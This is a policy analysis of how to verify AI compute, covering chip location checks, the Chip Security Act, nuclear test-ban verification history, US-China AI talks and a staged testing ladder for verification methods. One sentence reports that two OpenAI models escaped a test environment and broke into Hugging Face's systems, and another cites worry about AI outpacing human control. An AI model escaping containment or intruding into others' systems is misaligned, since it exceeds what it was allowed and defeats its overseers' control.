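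CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which suggests a higher cost than the IAPS figure, though the two studies probably priced different things. According to R Street, CSET found that signing replies in ordinary software was the cheapest and least secure option, while signing in hardware was the most secure but couldn't cover chips already in use. CSET therefore recommended firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip's basic functions.

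The CSET authors also think that the method's shortcomings have had too little attention. They think location checks would help by generating leads for investigators and making smuggling more expensive. Supporting this claim takes less evidence than showing that a method can certify that no chips are in China, because a source of leads can miss many smuggled chips and still be useful.

### From a House bill to the defence bill

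In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available and that Nvidia had already built much of it into its products. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. On 15 May eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

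That August, a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), would have required a mechanism on exported chips that "permits location verification". In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a broader version of the idea, which calls for reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern".

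This claim is better in one respect, because a regulator needs to know that a chip isn't in China but rarely needs its street address. It also allows methods that don't measure location at all.

The committee also relaxed the timetable. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the two versions of the bill. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the comparison rests on the bill's text.

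| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Commerce Department assesses stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce requires those mechanisms | "Shall" | "May", within two years of the assessment |

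By July, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), the Act was due to go into the Senate's defence bill along with two other chip measures. Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than half a century, so a measure included in it has an excellent chance of becoming law. R Street objects that this route has kept debate short. The push gained momentum in November after allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, although these provided no new evidence about whether location checks work. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, on a growing consensus for limits.

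*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to approve the bills, did so on 3 December. Negotiators were expected to release the final defence bill within days, but its text had not been published by 4 December. The wording discussed here is therefore the committee's, and the final deadlines and duties may differ.

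### "Feasible and appropriate"

The committee's text directs the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. The same sentence calls for "reliable verification", but only "to the maximum extent practicable". The passage doesn't specify how often a technique may fail or whom it must withstand. A technique can be feasible to build even if a competent smuggler could quickly defeat it.

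The reference to the day of enactment is odd because the requirement starts up to a year later. Read literally, it would exclude a technique perfected six months after enactment. The Secretary would have to choose from the methods that existed on that day, which, on the public evidence, are physical inspections, company records and prototype ping systems.

The Act would accept roughly those mechanisms. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations (presumably a company's own statements, not signed reports from hardware) and ping-based signals. The bill's definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and expressly includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Rehman reads this as about four options, any of which would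 satisfy the law, with the Commerce Department deciding which one applies.

The Act could therefore come into force without any chip answering a ping. Inspections do fairly well on CSET's criteria, but Rehman points out that "periodic" doesn't mean random or at short notice, and an owner who knows the date can move chips before the auditors arrive. Company statements are weaker still, since a smuggler's front company would readily sign a false one. The Act accepts methods of very different strength and leaves officials to judge how strong each one is.

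*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft that included some protections. It required the Secretary to make sure mandated mechanisms didn't create exploitable security weaknesses, and it put off more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down remotely, until after a feasibility study and a later review. The drafters asked for much less evidence for mechanisms that only report than for measures that could interfere with a customer's computing.

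### Who calls the technology ready

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "New" is fair, and "untested" is nearly so, because prototypes exist but nobody has published results from working data centres. "Potentially infeasible" is the hardest to defend. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that Nvidia itself has said software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop".

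Foster went further in a November interview with MIT Technology Review. He said Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in technical talks was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. The account is second-hand and comes from a sponsor of the bill, but it is consistent enough with Nvidia's public statement to be believable. If accurate, it shows that Nvidia could add the feature, but it is very weak evidence that smugglers couldn't get around it.

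Both sides have money at stake. Chipmakers could lose sales if tracking puts off foreign buyers or slows exports. GeoComply sells location verification, which a mandate would create a market for, and its *Location verification for export controls* invites compliance teams to book a demonstration. The firm also co-published a report urging Congress to pass the Act. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* predicts that location checks would be the main monitoring technique even though companies could choose others. These interests don't make either side wrong, but neither side's assurances can replace a test by someone with no financial stake in the result.

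R Street objects more to the security risks than to the feasibility of the checks. It argues that having the protected part of a chip answer outside messages would open a path for attackers, and that the landmark servers would be a second target. R Street seems to overstate the first risk when it concludes that the change would defeat the whole purpose of a trusted execution environment. Chips already send out temperature and power data, as the CAIS Action Fund notes, and a signed reply can be very small. But new firmware can introduce flaws, and a flaw in every exported chip would be far more serious than one in a single company's server. The bill's supporters would be wise to commission an independent review before the firmware ships.

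Industry groups have asked for proof "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since the same groups oppose the deployment that would supply the proof. That is a good reply to the demand as worded, but there is still a case for testing before a mandate. The prototype seismic network ran in more than 50 countries before any treaty required it. Governments paid for it and took part voluntarily, and the results exposed errors that engineers could then fix.

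### What would settle the argument

Much of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Honest companies know where their chips are, so they could answer pings for a few months and record how many replies arrived in time in each region. This would measure the false alarm rate and show how badly the method does near borders. If a system checked a million honest chips every week and 0.1 per cent failed to answer in time, investigators would get 1,000 false leads a week. Many would come from the same few buildings during maintenance, so investigators might need far fewer than 1,000 visits, but only a trial would show how many.

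To estimate how many smuggled chips the method misses, a regulator could move some chips between permitted countries without telling the people who run the landmarks, and see whether they noticed. If the system flagged 60 out of 60, the true miss rate for moves of that kind would probably be below 5 per cent. That figure would not apply to a smuggler with physical access to the chip and plenty of time to work on it, so a red team would need the same access. Tee and Happel's warning about keys suggests that the red team could be most useful if it targeted them.

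No trial will show how much smuggling the system deters, which the CSET team calls unknowable. Even if an independent body ran perfect tests, Congress could still have to guess whether the leads were worth the money.

The evidence also needs to be stronger when a failed check has more serious consequences. Foster plans stricter legislation next year that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs and a check of that licence before a chip could connect. Under the present bill, an honest owner would have to explain a false alarm, whereas under that proposal a false alarm could stop the owner's chips from working. A technical memo based on interviews with seven academics, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* like the IAPS study, recommends delay-based checks but would allow enforcement on the chip itself only after their accuracy and security had been thoroughly validated.

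### What the bill would produce by itself

None of the passages Rehman quotes requires a field trial, a red team or a published error rate, though two of them would generate some evidence.

The first is the reporting rule. Within a year, Commerce would have to require companies to tell its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted. Companies would also have to report signs of tampering, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Officials could divide these reports by the number of chips in service to learn how often checks fail, but they would have to investigate a sample to find out whether the cause was a fault or smuggling. The rule would produce no report if a smuggler successfully made a diverted chip appear to be in Malaysia, so a regulator could easily mistake a year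 with few reports for one with little smuggling.

The second is the assessment of stronger mechanisms, due within two years. Because chips must have their first mechanisms within one year, the formal study could arrive a year after companies had started to comply. An amendment that Huizenga (2026) proposed in June puts an assessment first. The assessment would begin on the day of enactment and seek to identify mechanisms that could reliably verify whether someone has diverted or accessed a chip, and an initial report to Congress would follow. If the final text keeps this order, lawmakers would receive a study early, but a study of other people's prototypes would not supply the missing field data.

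CSET proposes collecting the data during the rollout. BIS would first let companies use any method that met its standards, so that industry could develop and test alternatives. After a testing period, it would choose one or more methods to mandate. A certified third party would run the landmarks so that chipmakers weren't checking their own chips. The committee's text allows this plan but doesn't require it. If every exporter chose periodic audits in the first year, officials would end that year knowing no more about ping checks than they do now.

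Nvidia may provide an informal trial of location checks before the law does. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software if they operated outside the United States. Faisal says the software can track processors for US government audits. Dille (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, notes that Huang was due to testify to Congress that same week, so the timing was partly political. Still, the programme should produce thousands of daily readings from working data centres in several countries, the kind of record the industry association said was missing. Nvidia would hold the data, and it has an interest in a low count of diverted chips. BIS could ask for failure rates by country and plant in the sample a few chips that it has moved itself.

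## Who decides that the evidence is enough, and can the decision wait?

Tests can measure what a method misses, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, distinguishes monitoring, which gathers information, from verification, which is a judgement about compliance made at the political level. Detecting a violation is mostly a technical matter, but who rules that one has happened and how other states respond are political matters. Ifft adds that nobody can say in the abstract or in advance how good is "good enough".

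### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two governments argued over how many suspicious tremors inspectors could visit on each other's territory. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven, down from about 20 at the start of the decade. Each number reflected a judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and inspections were also an opportunity for spying. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert.

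The table shows how far science could have helped. It gives the chance that inspectors would visit at least one of five secret tests, assuming a state carried out one test a year for five years and inspectors chose which tremors to visit at random. It uses the two sides' 1958 estimates of the number of unexplained tremors, the lower one Soviet and the higher one American.

| Unexplained tremors a year | Three inspections a year | Seven inspections a year |
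|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | 88% |
| 100 | 14% | 30% |

Better seismology could reduce the number of unexplained tremors, which mattered at least as much as the number of inspections. Real inspectors would also have had better odds than these, because they would have gone to the most suspicious tremors first. But seismologists could not have said whether a 56 per cent chance of exposure would deter Moscow, or whether two-thirds of the US Senate would accept it.

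The negotiators also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so a compromise of five inspections might not have produced a treaty. The treaty they signed that August did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

### What "effective" means

American officials later described the standard as "adequate" verification in the 1970s and "effective" verification under the Reagan administration. Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

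Under Nitze's definition, engineers have to work out the smallest violation a system can detect and how long detection takes, while politicians have to decide what is militarily significant and whether they would really respond. For AI, the definition requires very fast detection, because an owner can copy a model as soon as training ends. A crude monitor that raises an alarm halfway through a training run could therefore be more useful than a very accurate one that reports a month after the run ends.

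A judgement that verification is effective can also expire. Ifft thought that verification of the US-Russian treaty New START had clearly been good enough by 2014. The State Department had certified that Russia was complying, and each side was using all 18 of its yearly inspections. In early 2023 the department reported that it could no longer certify Russian compliance, mainly because Russia was refusing inspections. The inspectors had lost the access their methods depended on, though the methods themselves were no worse.

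### The Senate vote of 1999

On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Approval needed 67. Opponents doubted that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without testing them, and doubted that anyone could detect very small foreign tests. Shortly before the vote, newspapers reported that the CIA could not monitor low-yield Russian tests precisely enough to be sure about compliance.

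The doubts about monitoring had some basis, because the treaty organisation had not yet certified any stations and senators were voting partly on a forecast of how well monitoring would work. But the prototype network had been running for nearly five years, and the United States also had its own monitoring system.

In 2002, a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, judged that a state could not confidently hide an underground explosion larger than one or two kilotons, even if it tried to muffle the signal. The panel also considered open testing by many states without the treaty far more dangerous to the United States than secret testing under it. A second panel reported in 2012, when most of the network was in place, that monitoring had improved further.

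The Senate has not voted on the treaty since 1999. By 2012 the evidence on detection was much stronger, so weak evidence can't have been the only obstacle. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, and no network can detect them all, so better seismometers could never satisfy a senator who insisted on certainty. But a senator who applied Nitze's standard could reasonably have been satisfied by 2002.

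Daley draws on a history of nuclear verification by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who finds that monitoring capability alone does not determine what counts as adequate verification. Technical evidence limits the range of defensible answers, and politicians choose within it. Daley expects the same political contest over compute thresholds, and expects it to favor whoever can present each imaginable evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable. Some of these objections will expose real defects. One way to identify those is to ask the objectors what test result would change their minds.

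### Daley's loop and the historical record

Daley's main argument is that the problems of verification make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see. The other side then can't be sure that the state is complying, and domestic opponents use this doubt to demand a higher standard. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Improving the monitoring software doesn't necessarily help, because software that is better at spotting a hidden training run is also better at deducing secrets from harmless data.

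Each part of this loop has a precedent, but some fit better than others. The 1963 talks match the beginning well, since Soviet fear of spying limited inspections and left Washington in doubt. But Washington then reduced its demand from about 20 inspections to seven, partly because research done without any new access had led American seismologists to lower their estimate of the number of Soviet earthquakes.

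The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests is a better match for the end of the loop. The United States doubted seismic estimates of Soviet test yields and demanded measurements on Soviet soil, which Moscow accepted only after relations had improved.

The standard rose in 1999 mostly because of objections about tiny tests and American warheads, rather than fear of spying. Opponents of an agreement can evidently find grounds for doubt other than restricted access.

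Under the START treaties, by contrast, access built confidence, which reduced the later demand for access. Ifft reports that the trust and openness built up under START I helped the two sides accept less frequent inspections of the destruction of missiles and bombers under New START.

The historical record therefore supports treating Daley's loop as a risk, but not as inevitable. Daley's claim that AI is more exposed to it is plausible, because AI improves detection, evasion and spying at once, but it is still a forecast. Daley also sets the condition that both states want warning of what the other is doing, which no amount of testing can ensure. A state that expects a small lead to become permanent would rather hide its work from its rival.

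### The case for starting early

Some lessons can be learned only by using a verification method. Under START I, mobile missiles carried unique serial numbers so that inspectors could tell them apart. This worked so well that New START extended it to all long-range missiles and heavy bombers. The test-ban network's problems with customs and spare parts likewise became apparent during provisional operation.

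Waiting may also mean losing the chance to require checks in hardware. Ansari expects that chance to last only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on how few H200 chips Chinese buyers have ordered from Nvidia while China builds its own chip industry. Bessent thinks that industry is probably many years behind, though he defends American chip policy and so has a reason to say this. Once China can supply itself, Washington will no longer be able to make a security feature a condition of sale.

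This argument is much stronger for installing equipment early than for trusting it early. A metering circuit can sit in a chip for years while engineers test it, but nobody can add one to a chip already in service. The drawback of installing it early is that any flaw in the circuit remains for the life of the chip.

Decision-makers should also compare the imperfect monitor with what governments have now. Ansari finds that the EU, the UK and the United States have all relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. For a domestic regulator, a monitor that catches half of all false reports would be a clear improvement.

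AI also leaves less time for preparation. If a generation of AI lasts 6 to 24 months, the seismologists' two decades would cover ten to forty generations.

People building AI have made a version of this argument. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July. Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and want the US government to support an international effort to build them. Their main worry is AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control. The statement came soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging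 Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The signatories wanted the option of a pause, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them and was quoted by Nolan. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. No company can slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals, so a rule that binds everyone also suits them commercially. Still, it is unusual for so many people at companies likely to be inspected to ask for the means of inspection. Their request is good evidence that the tools should exist soon, but it doesn't show whether any existing tool works or commit their employers to accept a monitor.

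### The case for holding back

A weak method can do harm if people trust it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is secretly training a forbidden model, and a year of monitoring produces no alarm. If the monitor would have caught a violation 95 per cent of the time, the government can reasonably lower its estimate to about 1 per cent. If the monitor catches only half of all violations, the estimate should fall only to 11 per cent. A government that trusted the wrong detection rate would therefore underestimate the chance of a violation by a factor of nine, and might slow its own work or dismantle other defences as a result.

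Verification in Iraq erred in both directions. IAEA inspections gave false assurance about the country until inspectors found its secret nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War. The opposite error can make an honest state suffer for years because nobody trusts the method that should clear it. Ifft recalls how long it later took inspectors with unlimited access to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles left, even though Scuds are large.

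The IAEA survived its failure in Iraq and developed better techniques because of it, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty already had more than 130 members and two decades of support. A new AI agreement would have no record of success, and its many opponents would seize on the first serious false alarm. Their criticism would be justified if the equipment had gone into use before anyone knew its false alarm rate.

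For any equipment that governments want to try early, evidence about leakage is more urgent than evidence about detection. Engineers can replace a detector that misses cheating, and on-site inspectors may catch what it missed, but a state can't take back a training method or model weights that its rival has copied. A leak would also confirm the fear of spying that starts Daley's loop and make the host more suspicious of the next proposal.

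The same equipment, with the same error rates, could be ready in one case and not in another, depending on what it would replace. The National Academies panel compared the test ban with having no ban, and by that comparison imperfect monitoring looked good. An AI method that would add a check where none exists should be judged the same way. But if a treaty had already shut the data centres, approving a weak monitor would replace a strong check with a poor one.

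### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The United States and China, the two governments that would matter most, have only started talking. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that during Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks before the visit left out chip export controls.

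Previews of the November round did not include verification. Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing models and to set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 玉渊谭天, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, is a fairly good guide to official thinking. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* listed a common scale for grading risks, rules for reporting incidents and a wider international framework. It also wanted consequences for a side that fails to report an incident. Such a penalty makes sense only if somebody can detect unreported incidents, so the two governments may arrive at verification through the reporting channel without having put it on the agenda.

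After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Compliance would be exceptionally hard to check, because the evidence lies inside command systems that neither side will open to the other. On 24 November, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the US-China AI dialogue as due that month. No account of its outcome appears to have come out by early December, so there is no public sign that verification was discussed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

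### Testing before there is a treaty

Joint technical tests can begin while governments are still far from an agreement. Daley recommends them because each side would learn what a method can do before its negotiators commit to a position. In 1963 the negotiators had two numbers and no shared measurements to argue from. Daley wants short test cycles that participants can revise, perhaps starting with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. AI laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists would test what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

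Ifft made a similar proposal for nuclear warheads, suggesting that the United States and Russia visit each other's production and dismantlement sites before negotiating detailed rules. The talks on START and on the 150-kiloton limit had shown the value of such visits. But joint research is easy to cancel. Ifft mentions an American-Russian programme on warhead safety and security that began in the 1990s and did not continue under the next US administration.

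Laboratories in the United States and China could run a first test on the same chip, Nvidia's H200, and compare error rates. It is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can obtain under licence, AsiaOne reports, and Amodo's pilot of network taps and recomputation also uses it. American participants might still need licences to share the monitoring technology. Information about attacks on the equipment would be harder to share, so measurement errors and false alarms would be easier to start with.

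*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which Shih and colleagues published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, is the most direct attempt to prepare for such work. Its twelve authors, from the United States, China and Europe, look for lessons in past cooperation and set out what the two countries should consider in developing verification tools through "mutually trusted R&D". They think finding an arrangement that both countries accept will take more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

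The paper shows that researchers from rival countries can agree on a description of the problem. The seismologists also did this before their governments were ready to negotiate, but they had a mandate from the disarmament conference in Geneva, and governments paid for their stations. Shih and colleagues have neither a mandate nor government funding, and the November dialogue would have been an obvious place to ask for both.

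## What should a method have to show at each stage before deployment?

If Washington and Beijing did give scientists a mandate for joint testing, the scientists would need to know what results to aim for. No government or standards body appears to have published a full sequence of tests for compute verification. The table therefore combines seven stages, each based on a precedent in arms control, computer security or a recent proposal on AI. Nobody has taken any method through all seven.

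A method passes or fails each stage only for a specific claim and a specific opponent. For example, a power monitor could pass every stage as a check on a site's electricity use but fail an early stage as a check for hidden training.

| Stage | Evidence required | Who produces it | What counts as failure | Which uses need it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and threat model | A text stating the claim, the smallest violation that matters, the opponent, and the tolerable rates of misses and false alarms | The parties or the regulator, with technical advisers | The parties can't agree, or no test result could contradict the claim | All three |
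| 2. Measured accuracy | Both error rates, with their ranges of uncertainty | The builder, then an independent group | The second group can't reproduce the rates, or they exceed the limits in the text | All three |
| 3. Red-team test | A report on every attack, with the time, skill, access and tools it took | A team outside the builder's control | An attack succeeds within the opponent's stated resources | All three, with a weaker opponent for domestic rules |
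| 4. Pilot | Records of slowdowns, breakdowns and leaks at a working data centre | The operator and the builder, with outside testers | Slowdown or leakage exceeds the agreed limit | All three |
| 5. Joint exercise | Verdicts on a mix of compliant and cheating sites | Staff from both sides, with a control team | The staff reach wrong verdicts, or can't reach one under the agreed procedure | Rivals; allies can use a tabletop version |
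| 6. Provisional operation | A year or more of uptime figures, alarms and their causes | The future verifier | Gaps are long enough to hide a violation, or staff can't keep up with the alarms | Rivals and allies; domestic rules if a fine could rest on the method alone |
| 7. Retesting | New results after any relevant change in hardware, firmware or workloads | The groups that ran the affected stages | The operator makes a change without review, or the new results miss the old limits | All three |

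The demands depend on the verifier's other powers. A domestic regulator can search premises and question staff under oath, so it has little need to rehearse inspections with the companies it regulates. Rival states have no such powers over each other and face the strongest opponent, so they need every stage. Ansari also considers voluntary checks among AI companies. These companies compete and can't search one another's buildings, so they would probably need about as much evidence as allied governments.

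### From a written claim to routine use

Stage 1 follows the Common Criteria, under which a maker writes down the threats before evaluators examine the defences. Daley also wants the parties to an AI agreement to settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one. Possible consequences include closer inspection and the suspension of access to each other's markets.

Claims about AI vary too much for anyone to test a general promise of "verification". The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions claims about the properties of a training run, the results of safety evaluations, the uses of a finished model, and the size and speed of computing resources. Each claim would need its own wording and limits, and usually its own instruments.

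The text also has to cover unclear results. In Cankaya's design, an operator fails an audit of declared work outright if it can't produce data that matches an earlier fingerprint. An investigation begins if a recomputed job doesn't match the declared one, since the cause could be an error or a lie. An investigation also begins if the two sides' checking machines disagree, and no result leaves the building. Cankaya doesn't specify what an investigation involves because that is partly a political question. The parties should settle it in stage 1, because after an alarm each will know which answer suits it.

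The IAEA's trials of environmental sampling, which took place at facilities whose activities the agency already knew, are a good model for stage 2. The 1984 seismic test supports involving a second group, because three competent centres processed much the same signals and produced three different lists of events.

A calculated error rate is only a target until someone measures it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing and publish how they divide it. In their example, research on making models more capable takes 66 per cent of a company's compute in normal times and 20 per cent during a slowdown. They consider the basic scheme too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat during one. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per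 cent of all the company's compute, a reported 20 per cent could really be 26. The drop from 66 would still be clear, but a legal limit of 22 per cent would be unenforceable. Measurements at a real company would show whether 6 per cent is achievable.

Stage 3 is modelled on the IAEA's vulnerability reviews, which are done by specialists from a different support programme. The sponsor sets the team's time, access and reward beforehand, along with the rule for publication. Baker and colleagues note that making a design public lets outsiders test the mechanism and lets rivals trust it, but also helps an operator look for ways to fool it. They suggest publishing some details and keeping others confidential. A red team should see all of them, because the method needs to stay safe even if its design leaks.

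Stage 4, a pilot, also comes from the IAEA, whose developers try prototypes in working nuclear plants. A data centre's owner will want to know how much the monitoring equipment slows the chips, since a 1 per cent slowdown across 100,000 chips is equivalent to losing 1,000 of them. If the speed of the same job varies by 3 per cent from run to run, testers would need about 140 runs with the equipment and 140 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1 per cent slowdown at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

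Pilots should also measure leakage, both by having testers try to infer the host's secrets from the monitor's output and by counting breakdowns. Cankaya warns that a rigged checking machine could fail on purpose, and that each such fault could pass one bit of secret information to the verifier. If so, 100 faults in a year would leak 100 bits, which is too little to copy a model but enough to convey a few sensitive figures. The two sides therefore need to agree on how many faults are normal, using the pilot's count as the baseline.

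Britain and Norway swapped roles in their warhead exercises, and American and Russian teams took turns writing the scenario in 1998. Stage 5 combines those ideas with the secret ground truth of the mock nuclear inspections. An exercise might cover 20 data centres, ten of which break the rule. Catching all ten would still be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 26 per cent, by the method used earlier for clean records. The exercise tests people and procedures, and the error rates have to come from stages with many more trials.

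At least one of the honest sites should have an innocent fault during the exercise, such as a software bug that makes recomputed jobs fail to match. The two sides would then have to work out together that nobody had cheated. If they can't do that in an exercise, they are unlikely to do it in a real dispute.

The test-ban network's provisional operation is the precedent for stage 6. Average uptime is a poor summary of such a period because it leaves out how long each gap lasted. A monitor that works 98 per cent of the time is off for 7.3 days a year. The draft treaty on superintelligence would monitor any run equal to about a week's work for 16 H100 chips. A single seven-day gap could hide a whole run of that size, but the same downtime spread over hundreds of short gaps might hide very little. The verifier should report the longest gap as well as the total downtime, and whether the operator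 could have chosen when the longest gap happened.

The last stage is a review after changes, modelled on the test-ban organisation's practice of reviewing a station after its operator replaces important equipment. The type of change determines which earlier stages a method has to repeat. New firmware in the part that signs evidence requires another red-team test. A new generation of chips alters power and traffic patterns, so testers would also have to measure accuracy again. A new kind of permitted workload could set off false alarms in a monitor like Kimpson's, which flags anything it hasn't learned. If smaller training runs become dangerous, the parties have to revise the original text to change the violation they want to catch.

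### Pilot first or red team first?

Baker and colleagues recommend a shorter sequence of development and pilots, then world-class red teaming, then manufacturing and adoption. They reason that the best red teams and the big manufacturers have little time to spare and shouldn't spend it on a design that a pilot would have changed anyway. They give this advice in a few lines addressed to funders and researchers, and don't specify what counts as passing.

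The seven stages put a red team before the pilot to protect the company hosting the pilot. A pilot places a new device beside that company's real models and customer data, and a competent attacker might find within weeks that the device leaks. If the pilot uses only openly published models and invented customer data, that reason no longer applies, and Baker's order, with the pilot first, is better.

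The two orders are compatible if the red teams differ in size. A small team could attack the equipment on a bench before anyone installs it, and the scarce experts could attack the complete system after the pilot, once the design is settled. The installed system needs this second round anyway, because installation creates new weaknesses, such as a cable that bypasses a network tap.

Lucid Computing combines the two steps in what it calls an "attacked pilot", in which an independent team tries to break a complete system on working machines. It describes the pilot as one stage in a series. Combining the steps saves time, but the builder may learn of a basic flaw only after paying for the whole installation.

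Manufacturing should come last for anything inside a chip, because a flaw there would last as long as the chip does. The order matters less for a tap that technicians can unplug. A government in a hurry could order thousands of taps while testing continues and accept that it might have to scrap some.

Baker's sequence has no joint exercise or provisional period, and the nuclear record is a good reason to add both. Organisations discovered bad generator fuel, a broken inventory database and spare parts held up at customs when they ran whole systems. Attacking a single device would not have revealed any of these problems.

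### Writing the tests into technical standards

In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) argues that much of the necessary technology already exists separately. Chips can attest to their identity and software, and data centres have cameras and access controls. Aarne, who works on compute policy at IAPS, wants to combine these so that outsiders can check a whole data centre. Precise standards are still missing, and Aarne says governments can't mandate a property or reach an agreement about it unless a standard defines it.

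The Chip Security Act illustrates the problem, because a court asked to interpret "feasible and appropriate" would have no technical document to consult.

Setting standards too early can also do harm. A standard that described today's network tap in detail would favour the firm that built the first one, and it could lock in a weakness that nobody had looked for yet. Standards for test methods carry less of this risk because they would define how to count a false alarm, report a red team's effort and measure slowdown, while leaving engineers free to change the equipment. Two laboratories in rival countries could then compare results without agreeing on a product. The attack scores of the Common Criteria are closer to this model than the protections listed in FIPS 140-3.

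Common record formats would also help early. Lucid Computing plans to publish the formats of its job list and its system's signed receipts, along with the red-team method it used and the results. Those documents could become first drafts for a standards committee. The committee would need members from outside the companies that sell the equipment, for the same reason that a builder shouldn't choose its own red team.

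Meeting equipment standards cannot make up for a badly chosen rule. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier could prove that a model scored below a limit on a safety test, and the model could still be dangerous because the test measured the wrong thing. They treat work on evaluations as a necessary companion to verification research.

### Three methods on the ladder

The table places each of three methods at the highest stage that public evidence supports as of early December 2026. Classified work could justify a higher or lower stage.

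| Method | Claim | Highest stage | Next evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based location checks | This chip is not in a forbidden country | 1 | Field error rates, reproduced by a group other than the chipmaker |
| Attestation | This chip started with this software | 2 for ordinary commercial use | A fixed-condition attack by a team with the chip in its hands |
| Recomputation with network taps | This cluster ran only the declared jobs | 1, with the threat model unfinished | Measured mismatch rates on honest work |

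#### Delay-based location checks

Location checks have the clearest claim of the three, and smugglers are the obvious opponent. A regulator could quickly complete the stage 1 text by adding the share of smuggled chips it is willing to miss.

No method is at Stage 2, because nobody has published field data on how often a check catches a diverted chip or wrongly flags one that wasn't diverted. The spread of Nvidia's tracking software would show only that the software runs, not that location checks have matured. A product can reach the top of the technology readiness scale through wide use while nobody outside the company knows its error rates.

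These checks could move through the stages quickly for domestic use, since trials with honest owners and secretly moved chips would measure both error rates within months. Foster's proposed licence check would also need provisional operation, because an error could stop chips from working.

#### Attestation

Attestation is the most mature of the three for a narrow claim. Cloud customers can already check remotely that a chip is a genuine Nvidia part with current security updates. That use is roughly stage 2, though nobody appears to have published failure rates in the form a verifier would want.

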